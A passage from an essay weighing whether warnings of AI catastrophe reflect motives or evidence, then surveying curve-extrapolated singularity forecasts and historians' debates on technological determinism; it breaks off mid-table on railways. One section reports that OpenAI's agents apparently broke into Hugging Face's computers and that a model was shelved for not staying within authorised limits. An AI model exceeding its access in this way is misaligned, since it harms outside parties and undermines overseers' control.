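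On the page for his *AI History Project*, Haigh describes talk of imminent revolution as a thread that runs through the field from the 1950s onward. But such talk was less common in some periods. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, reviewed the old forecasts and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. Many had learned from the failure of earlier optimism. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly in commercial programs for narrow tasks. Haigh himself mentions in his column a 1977 textbook that gave the field's aims as making computers more useful and understanding intelligence.

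Open Philanthropy also found that people commonly exaggerate the hype of AI's early years. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) notes that insiders and developers wrote most histories of AI, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of any of them.

### What a motive can show

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but benzene does have a ring structure. Likewise, AI could cause human extinction even if everyone who predicts it got the idea from biblical prophecy and has a financial interest in AI.

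Motives matter when people rely on testimony. Most of us cannot judge the technical case about AI, so we give some weight to experts' worry. That weight would disappear only if the experts would say the same thing whether or not it were true. The religious argument depends on their saying it because they or their audiences crave an ending, and the interest argument on their saying it because they benefit from raising alarm.

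Bayes's rule shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then learns that many experts have warned of it. She should multiply her starting odds, 1 to 9, by the chance of such warnings if the danger is real, divided by their chance if it is not. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| How experts behave | Chance they warn if the danger is real | Chance they warn if it is not | Reader's new estimate |
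|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly follow the evidence | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| They warn either way | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| They warn less when the danger is real | 45% | 90% | 5% |

Bad motives can make the experts' testimony worthless but, like the fortune-teller's bad record, they are not evidence that the prediction is false. The estimate falls below 10% only in the last row, where experts are less likely to warn of a real danger than of an imaginary one. Companies sometimes behave this way, as cigarette makers did when they denied for decades that their product killed people. But this example is a problem for the advertising theory, because it suggests that firms with a hazardous product would rather hide the hazard. A doubter could reply that AI companies advertise remote and flattering dangers while keeping quiet about the ones that could get them sued.

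The history of AI partly tests whether experts would give the same warnings regardless of the evidence. Experts talked less about human-level machines after 1973, then returned to the subject once neural networks had begun to exceed expectations. The human appetite for apocalypse presumably persisted throughout. But funding also rose and fell, so money could explain part of the change.

Some people warned about AI before there was an industry to promote. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together" and expected machines to outwit their masters, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. He had little reason to promote the AI brand, since McCarthy had chosen the name partly to get away from him. Kahn (2024) describes other warnings from the same period in *Researchers in 1964 were already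 warning about the risks of AI*.

Researchers can also ask people directly why they gave a warning. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, most of them early signatories. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signatories. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power. Some wanted to push regulators to act, and one thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

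The sample was small and self-selected, and the paper was written for a university course and not peer reviewed. Its findings still make such letters less useful to both sides, because few of these people seem to have been advertising anything and few were testifying that human extinction was near.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 some AI companies paused training or held back a product, which they would not have done if their alarm were only advertising. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after finding that its AI agents had probably broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety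 tests*, 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter on the speed of AI development.

These steps look costly because a shelved model earns nothing while rivals keep selling theirs, and employees who own shares in an AI company could lose money if it slows down. Sceptics answer that most of the delays were short, and that a company might lose far more by releasing a model that attacked somebody else's computers. They add that regulation can favour large firms. If a compulsory audit costs ten million dollars, OpenAI can pay for it, but a start-up with five million in the bank cannot. A company might therefore profit from the rules that its warnings bring about. This motive explains the warnings better than it explains the shelved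 model, although publicly giving up revenue does make a company's warnings more believable.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took seriously the danger of agents that exceed their limits, so it is hard to maintain that the companies invent every danger they describe. An agent that ignores its limits is also a small, local case of lost human control. But the pauses are much weaker evidence about extinction. A carmaker that recalls a model with faulty brakes clearly believes the brakes can fail, but nobody infers that it expects cars to wipe out humanity. The interviews by Struckman and Kupiec are a reason not to guess from a signature on the employees' letter which danger the signer had in mind.

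### The doubters' interests

Doubters can also have something to gain. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Vinsel's essay on criti-hype excellent. A company that develops AI benefits if people believe that critics magnify imaginary dangers. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, went further that year in a manifesto that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Historians have a milder interest, since people would have less reason to consult them if the past stopped being a guide to the future.

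Scholars with no obvious financial stake also disagree. Wiener, who raised the alarm, held a university post, as do Haigh and Acemoglu, who doubt the grander claims. Discounting predictions because of their makers' motives therefore does not settle the matter, and the doubters need arguments about AI itself, which they have made mostly in the press. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that rigorously develops the case against existential risk.

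Haigh offers evidence that readers can check without asking what he stood to gain. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles her chance of winning by switching to the remaining door. ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then changed a word or two of the puzzle in six ways, so that switching no longer helped, and each time ChatGPT still recommended a switch. In one version, the host had revealed the car behind the door he opened. Haigh published these results in February 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the results may no longer hold, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer model.

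## Predictions that extend a curve to a date

Anyone can check a forecast that comes from a formula, whatever its author stood to gain. Since 1909 several writers have fitted a curve to past data, usually on population or economic output, and extended it to the year when it reaches infinity. In most of these forecasts the "end of human history" means a break in growth, and in a few it also means change that cannot be predicted. A curve of output cannot show whether people will survive that year or still be in control.

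### Henry Adams and the square roots

The American historian Henry Adams finished an essay called "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after his death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams took the idea from chemistry, where ice turns to water and water to steam at critical points. He thought human thought also passed through phases, and that each one went by much faster than the last. His calculation runs as follows:

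1. The mechanical phase began around 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and ended in 1900. It lasted 300 years.
2. Each phase lasts the square root of the one before. The religious phase before 1600 must then have lasted 300², or 90,000 years, which roughly suited what anthropologists believed about the age of human thought.
3. The electric phase lasts √300 years, which Adams rounded to seventeen and a half, and ends in 1917.
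4. The ethereal phase, named after the ether that physicists of the time believed filled space, lasts √17.5 years, or about four. It brings thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last another hundred years. In that case the later phases would last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, and the limit would come in about 2025. He was unsure what would happen then. Thought might stop advancing, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change from water to vapour.

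Both dates have passed. The method was also unsound, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If 300 years is measured in years, the square root is about 17 years. If it is measured as 3,600 months, the square root is 60 months, or five years.

| Unit for the 300 years | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
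| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |

If Adams had counted in months instead of years, his method would have put the limit of thought more than three years before he finished the essay. The series also has no natural end. Phases of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years would follow the four-year one, and the phases would continue forever, with their lengths approaching one year rather than zero. The series ends in 1921 only because Adams could think of no phase after the ethereal one.

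Historians disagree about how seriously Henry Adams meant his predictions. Burich's *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* discusses a companion essay from 1910 that applied the physics of heat to history. Most scholars have followed William Jordy, who in 1952 blamed the essay on Adams's poor grasp of science and his craving for one simple scheme. A few think Adams was deliberately pushing scientific determinism to an absurd conclusion. His brother Brooks wrote that Henry loved paradox but was deeply serious about his philosophy. Fisher and Severini count Henry as an overlooked forerunner of people who now expect a singularity.

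### Infinite population on a Friday

The next famous date had far better data behind it. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, found that one formula matched them with a typical error of about 7%:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

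Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population multiplied by the years remaining until 2026.87 is always roughly 179 billion. The population therefore doubles each time the remaining years halve, and it becomes infinite at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. The paper's title gives the day as Friday the 13th, which was von Foerster's birthday. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni magazine, calls the formula tongue-in-cheek.

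The reasoning behind the prediction was serious, though. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. People can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive and may grow faster. Von Foerster and colleagues also checked how stable their date was, and found that with the evidence available in their day, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30.

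| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still slightly above the formula's prediction. The formula gives about 1.7 trillion people for the first week of October 2026.

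The trend had begun to break long before 1994. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. For most of history, people who produced more food raised more children, until income per person was back near subsistence. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) describes how this link reversed after the Industrial Revolution, so that higher incomes now go with slower population growth, a change demographers call the demographic transition. One common explanation is that better technology made schooling more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and educate them for longer. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

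The paper had called for smaller families and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would keep the average family at just above two children. China later imposed strict limits, but in most countries couples had fewer children without any such control. The paper's forecast that population would approach infinity was also conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Growth did not continue that way, so the forecast failed, and nobody could have foreseen this from how well the curve had fitted the previous hundred generations.

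### Why the curve reaches infinity

Von Foerster's formula is one case of hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size. Suppose that output *Y* grows according to

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

Dividing by *Y* gives the growth rate, *g* = *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, so the economy gets very large but is finite at every date. If *b* is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.

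Since *Y* grows at the rate *g*, *Y*^*b* grows at the rate *bg*, and so does *g* itself, which means d*g*/d*t* = *bg*². Therefore 1/*g* changes at the rate −(1/*g*²) × *bg*² = −*b*. It falls by *b* every year until it reaches zero, when growth becomes infinite. The explosion therefore comes 1/(*b* × *g*) years from now, where *g* is the present growth rate.

With growth at 3% a year, 1/*g* is 33.3. If *b* is 0.5, 1/*g* falls by 0.5 a year and reaches zero in 67 years.

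| Years from now | Growth rate | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 times |
| 50 | 12% | 16 times |
| 60 | 30% | 100 times |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 times |

For half of this period growth stays below 6%, a rate that many countries have reached, so ordinary growth today is consistent with an explosion in the 2090s. But the date is extremely sensitive to *b*. If *b* is 0.25, the explosion is 133 years away, and if *b* is zero, it never happens.

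Economists have a reason to think that *b* was above zero for much of the past, which is that any number of people can use the same idea, unlike a loaf of bread. Roodman illustrates this with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, as building a second copy of the economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation people have four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

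Standard growth theory avoids the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for that theory, joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any limit, and another to say it will do so "before Christmas".

### Kremer, Hanson and Roodman

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used estimates of world population going back a million years to test the link between population and ideas. He assumed that until recently most people lived near subsistence, so each improvement in technology led to more people, who then had more ideas. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives his estimate of *b* for the period up to 1960 as 1.22. Kremer also found support for this mechanism that did not rely on the shape of a curve, by comparing regions that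 rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest of them, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, while the people of tiny Flinders Island, off Tasmania, had died out.

Robin Hanson, another economist, saw the past as a few long periods of steady growth separated by sudden changes of speed. In a 2000 paper, he fitted three such periods to two million years of world output. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and is about 140 times as fast again under industry. If another period begins with a jump of similar size, output will double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought very large changes were likely within a century. His forecast doesn't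 have output becoming infinite, but it rests on only two earlier jumps, and nobody has found a simple theory that explains them.

Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the most careful of these models. He estimated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first figure is simply four million people times $400 each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, and the last is $73.6 trillion. He then added random shocks to the hyperbolic formula to represent events such as the Black Death, and ran it thousands of times. In one run the economy exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it still had not by 5000 CE.

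His best estimate of *b* was 0.55. Starting from output in 2019, he calculated a median explosion year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He put the chance that no explosion would ever happen at about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, because Roodman's ranges don't account for the chance that he chose the wrong kind of formula. He also found that the model fits some periods badly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulated futures. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high, given everything before them, and the four since 1990 were unusually low.

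Under the rule for the date of the explosion, with *b* at 0.55, output would become infinite 28 years after 2019 only if the economy had been growing at about 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. It was growing at between 3% and 4%. Calculating the date from that rate instead of from the size of the economy moves the explosion to between 2064 and 2080. Growth per person in the richest countries has also not accelerated for more than a century. In the United States it has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820.

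Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread and even short delays keep output finite. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. In one simulation with four inputs, he gave an imaginary Stone Age economy one unit of labour and 0.03107 units of each other input, and it sank into permanent poverty. With 0.03117 units, its growth took off around 1800. In another version, the growing economy used up its natural resources, and output crashed soon after the take-off.

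### How good the ancient data are

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, traced Kremer's world population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in a much older book. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) concludes that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that it was speeding up steadily before then. A single large increase in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration.

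An error in one ancient population estimate can make slowing growth look like accelerating growth. Commonly used estimates put the world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,140 years after it, so growth accelerated. But if the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, it doubled about every 1,670 years before the year 1 and every 2,040 years after it, so growth slowed. An error of that size would not surprise anyone who studies the ancient world.

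The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on the essay, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use. But he argued that growth accelerated fairly continuously after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with several separate growth rates should fit better because it has more numbers to adjust. Roodman, in his reply, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *b* equals 1, when any value above zero leads to an explosion. He also conceded that growth may have come in bursts, and that the bursts may all be over. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration.

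Garfinkel's objection weakens the predicted dates more than the general idea that growth could jump again. If the Industrial Revolution was a single jump, the years before it contain no trend to extend to 2047. But that jump still raised growth roughly tenfold, so history doesn't support the view that growth rates are fixed. Anyone who expects another jump needs to explain what will cause it.

### Kurzweil's milestones and Modis's S-curves

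Kurzweil's singularity in the mid-2040s depends on technology in general, which is harder to measure than population. People who study it often start from a list of milestones and look at the gaps between them. In 1947 the French writer François Meyer proposed four upswings in human development, dated to 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 0.4 times the one before. If the pattern continues, the next gaps are 260 years, 104 years, 42 years and so on. They add up to about 430 years, so the milestones would crowd together without limit around 2180.

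Such lists are unreliable because people remember recent events in much more detail than distant ones. A writer in 1750 would probably have found milestones clustered near 1750. Adams's phases have this weakness too, since two of his four begin within his own lifetime or just after it.

Modis instead expects an S-curve, in which growth follows d*Y*/d*t* = *rY*(1 − *Y*/*M*), where *M* is a ceiling. When *Y* is 5% of the ceiling, growth is 95% as fast as it would be with no ceiling. Early data therefore contain little information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Modis's failed forecast of internet use is one example. An older one is the S-curve that Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted to the American census in 1920, which had a ceiling of 197 million people. The United States passed that number in the 1960s and now has more than 340 million.

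Kurzweil accepts that each single technology follows an S-curve. But as Fisher and Severini describe his view, a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, so progress as a whole is "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last. This happened in computing, where transistors replaced vacuum tubes and chips replaced separate transistors, but not in passenger flight, where airliners are no faster than they were in 1970. Modis is right that growth in a finite world must level off eventually, but that doesn't help much in predicting the next fifty years unless someone can work out where the limit is. Kurzweil, for his part, has to assume that a new technology will always arrive in time to replace the old one.

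### Whether AI could restore the feedback

The best argument for a future explosion relies on how growth accelerated in the past, not on Adams's phases or Kurzweil's milestones. Larger output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas, until the demographic transition broke the link between output and population. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) charts the time the world economy took to double, which had been on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century.

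AI might restore the link between a society's wealth and its number of researchers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. If machines can do the work of researchers, a richer society can build more of them without waiting for its population to grow. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that this account explains why growth has not accelerated since 1880. When each idea is harder to find than the last, a society needs more and more researchers just to keep growth steady.

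A simple model shows what this argument requires. Let *A* be the stock of knowledge and *L* the number of researchers, and suppose that, in suitable units, the growth rate of knowledge is *L*/*A*^*β*. The larger *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If *L* is fixed, the growth rate falls toward zero. If *L* rises by 1% a year, knowledge eventually grows by 1%/*β* a year. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work Roodman cites, put *β* at about 3 for the United States, so knowledge would eventually grow by only about a third of 1% a year.

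Suppose machines do all the research and all the other work as well. Call their number *K*. Output is *A* × *K*, and a share *s* of it goes into building more machines, so *K* grows at the rate *sA*. Knowledge grows at the rate *K*/*A*^*β*. After a while *K* becomes proportional to *A*^(*β*+1), and the growth rate of knowledge approaches *sA*/(*β* + 1). That rate is proportional to *A*, so growth is hyperbolic with *b* = 1. The explosion still comes however large *β* is, although a larger *β* delays it.

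The model gives a reason for an explosion but no useful date. Once *K* and *A* have settled into this pattern, the time left before the explosion is (*β* + 1) divided by the growth rate of the number of machines. If *β* is 3, the explosion is a century away if the number of machines grows by 4% a year, and less than six years away if it doubles every year. History before computers provides almost no evidence about which growth rate is closer to the truth.

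The philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of the singularity need very strong evidence because they predict that progress will keep accelerating for a long time. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that physical limits will eventually slow the improvement of computers, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. He also argues that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. In the model above, harder ideas only delay the explosion, but a slow step can prevent it. For example, if a new drug needs a six-year trial, it will take at least six years to reach patients, even if a machine designs it in an afternoon.

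To test whether such steps matter across the whole economy, the economist William Nordhaus asked how easily computers and software can replace the other inputs to production. Suppose the price of computing halves. If a firm then buys more than twice as much, because computers can replace its other inputs, computing takes up a larger share of its budget. If it buys less than twice as much, because it still needs the other inputs, that share falls, and the slow parts of the business come to dominate its costs. Ever cheaper computing can push up the growth of the whole economy without limit only in the first case.

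Nordhaus therefore looked for signs such as a rising share of income going to owners of capital and faster productivity growth. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had slowed, and in a 2021 paper he concluded that the singularity was not near. His figures come from before the present generation of AI, when firms bought computers that helped people do research. Davidson's argument depends on machines that can replace the researchers. The same tests could detect that change, but probably not until machines had taken over a large part of the work.

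## What historians have found that technologies change

Historians usually study one machine and ask what people did differently after adopting it, whereas a growth curve represents technology as a single quantity that rises over time. Their findings are relevant mainly to two meanings of "the end of human history", the loss of human control and a break in growth, because both are predictions about how a society changes as a technology spreads. Many historians suspect that such predictions rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines the shape of society.

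### Strong and weak determinism

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner divided this idea into two questions: whether technologies arrive in a fixed order, and whether a technology forces a particular kind of society on the people who use it.

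Heilbroner thought technologies appear in a rough order, because several people often invent the same thing at about the same time and nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Each stage also needs skills from the one before. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in the first century, but a useful engine needed large iron cylinders, and even in the 1770s James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit one.

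Heilbroner was more cautious about society. A steam-powered factory needs workers to gather in one place and work while the machines run, whereas a craftsman with hand tools can work at home. But the Soviet Union ran similar factories and called itself socialist, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He called his position "soft determinism", a term from the psychologist William James. He was sure that computers would bring more technicians and bureaucrats, but could not say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge. He also believed that the free play of market forces was declining. The number of technicians did grow, but his forecast about markets held up less well, since the American and British governments were deregulating their economies by the 1980s.

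Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, reprinted his essay in their collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994). The editors distinguish two forms of determinism, which Conley summarises for students in *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*. In the hard form, the power to change society comes from the technology itself, so its arrival determines what follows. In the soft form, technology is one part of a social, economic, political and cultural setting, and the same machine can have different effects in different places. According to Smith, historians who closely study the origins of technologies generally see them as social products that democracies can control.

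In *Introductory essay*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999) reject the hard form as a theory of society but keep the soft one. The political theorist Langdon Winner had feared that a country powered by plutonium would need more police surveillance to prevent theft, which would somewhat restrict civil liberties. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that this had not happened, but they think he was right to ask what else a society accepts when it adopts a technology. They object more firmly to the idea that technology changes by itself, because people who believe it try to adapt to new machines when they could shape them.

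In a passage reprinted in The New Atlantis, Leo Marx criticizes the way people write about machines. His example is the common claim that the cotton-picking machine set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities. He says this claim diverts attention from the economic and political relations between people that caused the upheaval. The dates support him, since more than a million black southerners had moved north before 1940, and manufacturers began selling cotton pickers in large numbers only after that. The machine may still have pushed more people out in the later, larger wave.

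A determinist can reply that competition leaves people with little choice. After American warships forced their way into Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's rulers could see, whether or not they liked steamships and modern guns, that a country without them was at the mercy of countries that had them. Within twenty years Japan had a new government, a conscript army and a railway. Vinge expected the same pressure to drive AI forward. But competition does not determine every detail, and rivals sometimes agree to limits, as they did in the nuclear test ban of 1963.

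Under hard determinism, people would lose control of AI once machines reached a certain level of ability, regardless of the law. Under soft determinism, capable machines make a loss of control more likely, but how much more likely depends on laws, companies and rivalries between states.

### The stirrup and feudalism

Historians tested a strong claim of this kind in a long dispute about the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr argued that it had produced feudalism, the system in which a lord granted land to a warrior in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. His argument went like this:

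1. Stirrups reached the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and Germany, in the early eighth century.
2. Their ruler, Charles Martel, saw that a rider braced by stirrups could strike with a lance using the weight of the horse, not just the strength of his arm.
3. Fighting this way required warhorses, armour and years of training, all of which were expensive.
4. Charles and his successors paid for it by giving land to mounted warriors, and this arrangement grew into feudalism.

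White wrote of the stirrup that few inventions had had "so catalytic an influence on history". In 1963 Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked White's book in the journal *Past & Present*. Sawyer, who wrote the part on the stirrup, accused White of "technical determinism". Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, dates White's defeat to 1970, when Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published detailed evidence from medieval sources and Bachrach rebutted the theory point by point.

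White's chronology was wrong. Arab accounts of Charles's victory over a Muslim army near Tours in 732 describe the Franks fighting on foot. Surviving pictures show no western riders using stirrups until at least a century after White's date. Even in 1066 the Anglo-Saxons, who had stirrups, got off their horses to fight the Normans at Hastings. The Bayeux Tapestry, made about fourteen years later, shows many Norman riders throwing their lances or stabbing overarm, rather than charging with lances tucked under their arms as White's theory predicts.

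The mechanical claim also failed. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, rebuilt a Roman cavalry saddle from archaeological finds, and the historian and horsewoman Ann Hyland rode with it. Its four horns held a rider firmly enough for them to thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the strength of lance blows. Stirrups made the blows less than 30% stronger, while fifteenth-century saddles and lance rests doubled the energy that reached the target.

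Comparisons with other armies did the most to discredit the idea that stirrups cause feudalism. Sloan (1994) points out in *The Stirrup Controversy* that armoured cavalry fought successfully without stirrups long before 700. The Byzantine Empire adopted stirrups around 600 and kept a professional army without developing a feudal system. Sloan adds that the causation could run the other way. The German military historian Hans Delbrück had argued that Frankish warriors insisted on fighting as individual heroes, and such men would naturally choose to fight on horseback.

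White lost the argument because he had made a definite claim, with a place, a date and a mechanism, that people could check against texts, pictures and a real saddle. The evidence could not settle where feudalism did come from, and historians still disagree about it. Many doubt that "feudalism" describes a single system. The stirrup theory survives among non-specialists, and Hemming quotes a 2021 undergraduate textbook whose account is very close to White's.

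White's more cautious remarks have held up better. In the same book he wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". He also argued that the heavy plough, which could turn the wet clay soils of northern Europe, had helped the region's population and towns to grow. Hilton attacked this claim too. But in 2016 the economists Thomas Andersen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard compared regions with and without such soils, before and after the plough spread around the year 1000. They attributed more than a tenth of the rise in population density and town growth to the plough. A soft determinist would expect this kind of result, since the plough had a sizeable effect in places with the right soil but did not by itself remake society.

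### The printing press

The dispute about printing has lasted longer, and new evidence has not settled it. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print transformed European learning. When scribes copied a table of star positions by hand, each copy added new mistakes. A printer could set the table once and print a thousand copies, and an astronomer in another city who found an error could tell every other owner where to correct it. Eisenstein called this "typographical fixity" and, in a passage that A Working Library reproduces, described it as "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning". Scholars no longer had to spend their lives recovering scattered fragments of old knowledge, so they could improve on it.

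Adrian Johns rejected almost all of this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). As the London Review of Books' *Pens and Heads* explains, he thinks printed books were as unreliable as manuscripts until at least the nineteenth century. Booksellers pirated popular works, and readers could not be sure that the author had written what was on the page. Even authorised copies varied. Printers corrected Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 while printing it, and bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together. In Johns's view, people made print trustworthy through booksellers' guilds, licensing, scientific societies and eventually copyright law. In a later review, he called the notion of Gutenberg's "printing revolution" widely shared, apparently intuitive and hard to dislodge.

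The two sides agree on most of the facts. Piracy was common, but a pirated book still carried an argument to readers. In a passage included in the University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, the historian A. G. Dickens writes that thirty works by Martin Luther probably sold well over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Those copies could spread the Reformation even if no two were identical. Johns's evidence therefore weakens the claim that print fixed the text much more than the claim that it spread ideas quickly and cheaply. Eisenstein was also more careful than her title suggests. Trettien, in *Eisenstein 1983*, quotes her as saying she regarded printing as "an agent, not the agent" of change.

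Peter Stallybrass, a scholar of early books, reports that most specialists think Johns discredited Eisenstein, but he believes her main argument is even stronger than she realised. One of his reasons is that printing led people to write more by hand. Gutenberg's shop printed indulgences, certificates that reduced the punishment for sins, with blanks for handwriting the buyer's name and the date. Forms like these brought print to people who never bought a book.

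Economists have tried to measure the effects of the printing press by comparing cities. Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60% more between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without one. Printers may have chosen cities that were already likely to grow, so he also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, because it affected which cities got presses early but had little to do with their prospects. Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant a century later.

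These comparisons support Eisenstein on the spread of ideas but do not show that printing makes a Reformation inevitable. Chinese printers had used carved wooden blocks since at least the ninth century, and Koreans were printing with metal type by 1377, before Gutenberg was born. Neither country had a religious revolution like Europe's. A press could have a huge effect in Germany because many small states competed there, and a preacher banned in one could publish in the next. Nobody can observe sixteenth-century Europe without printing, so historians still disagree about how much of the change printing caused.

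### Railways and the next best thing

In the 1960s economic historians began to put numbers on such questions. Many Americans had called the railway indispensable to their country's growth. Robert Fogel, who later shared a Nobel prize, tested this in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by asking what the United States would have lost in 1890 if it had used boats and wagons instead. His measure was the social saving:

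social saving = cost of moving the same goods by the next best means − cost of moving them by rail

Fogel began with wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the Midwest to the East and South. At the freight rates of the day, sending all of it by water would have cost $38 million less than sending it by rail. Merchants used the railways anyway, so he looked for the costs of water transport that freight rates left out.

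| Cost of doing without railways on long routes, 1890 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost or damaged on the way | 6 |
| Moving goods from one vessel or vehicle to another | 16 |
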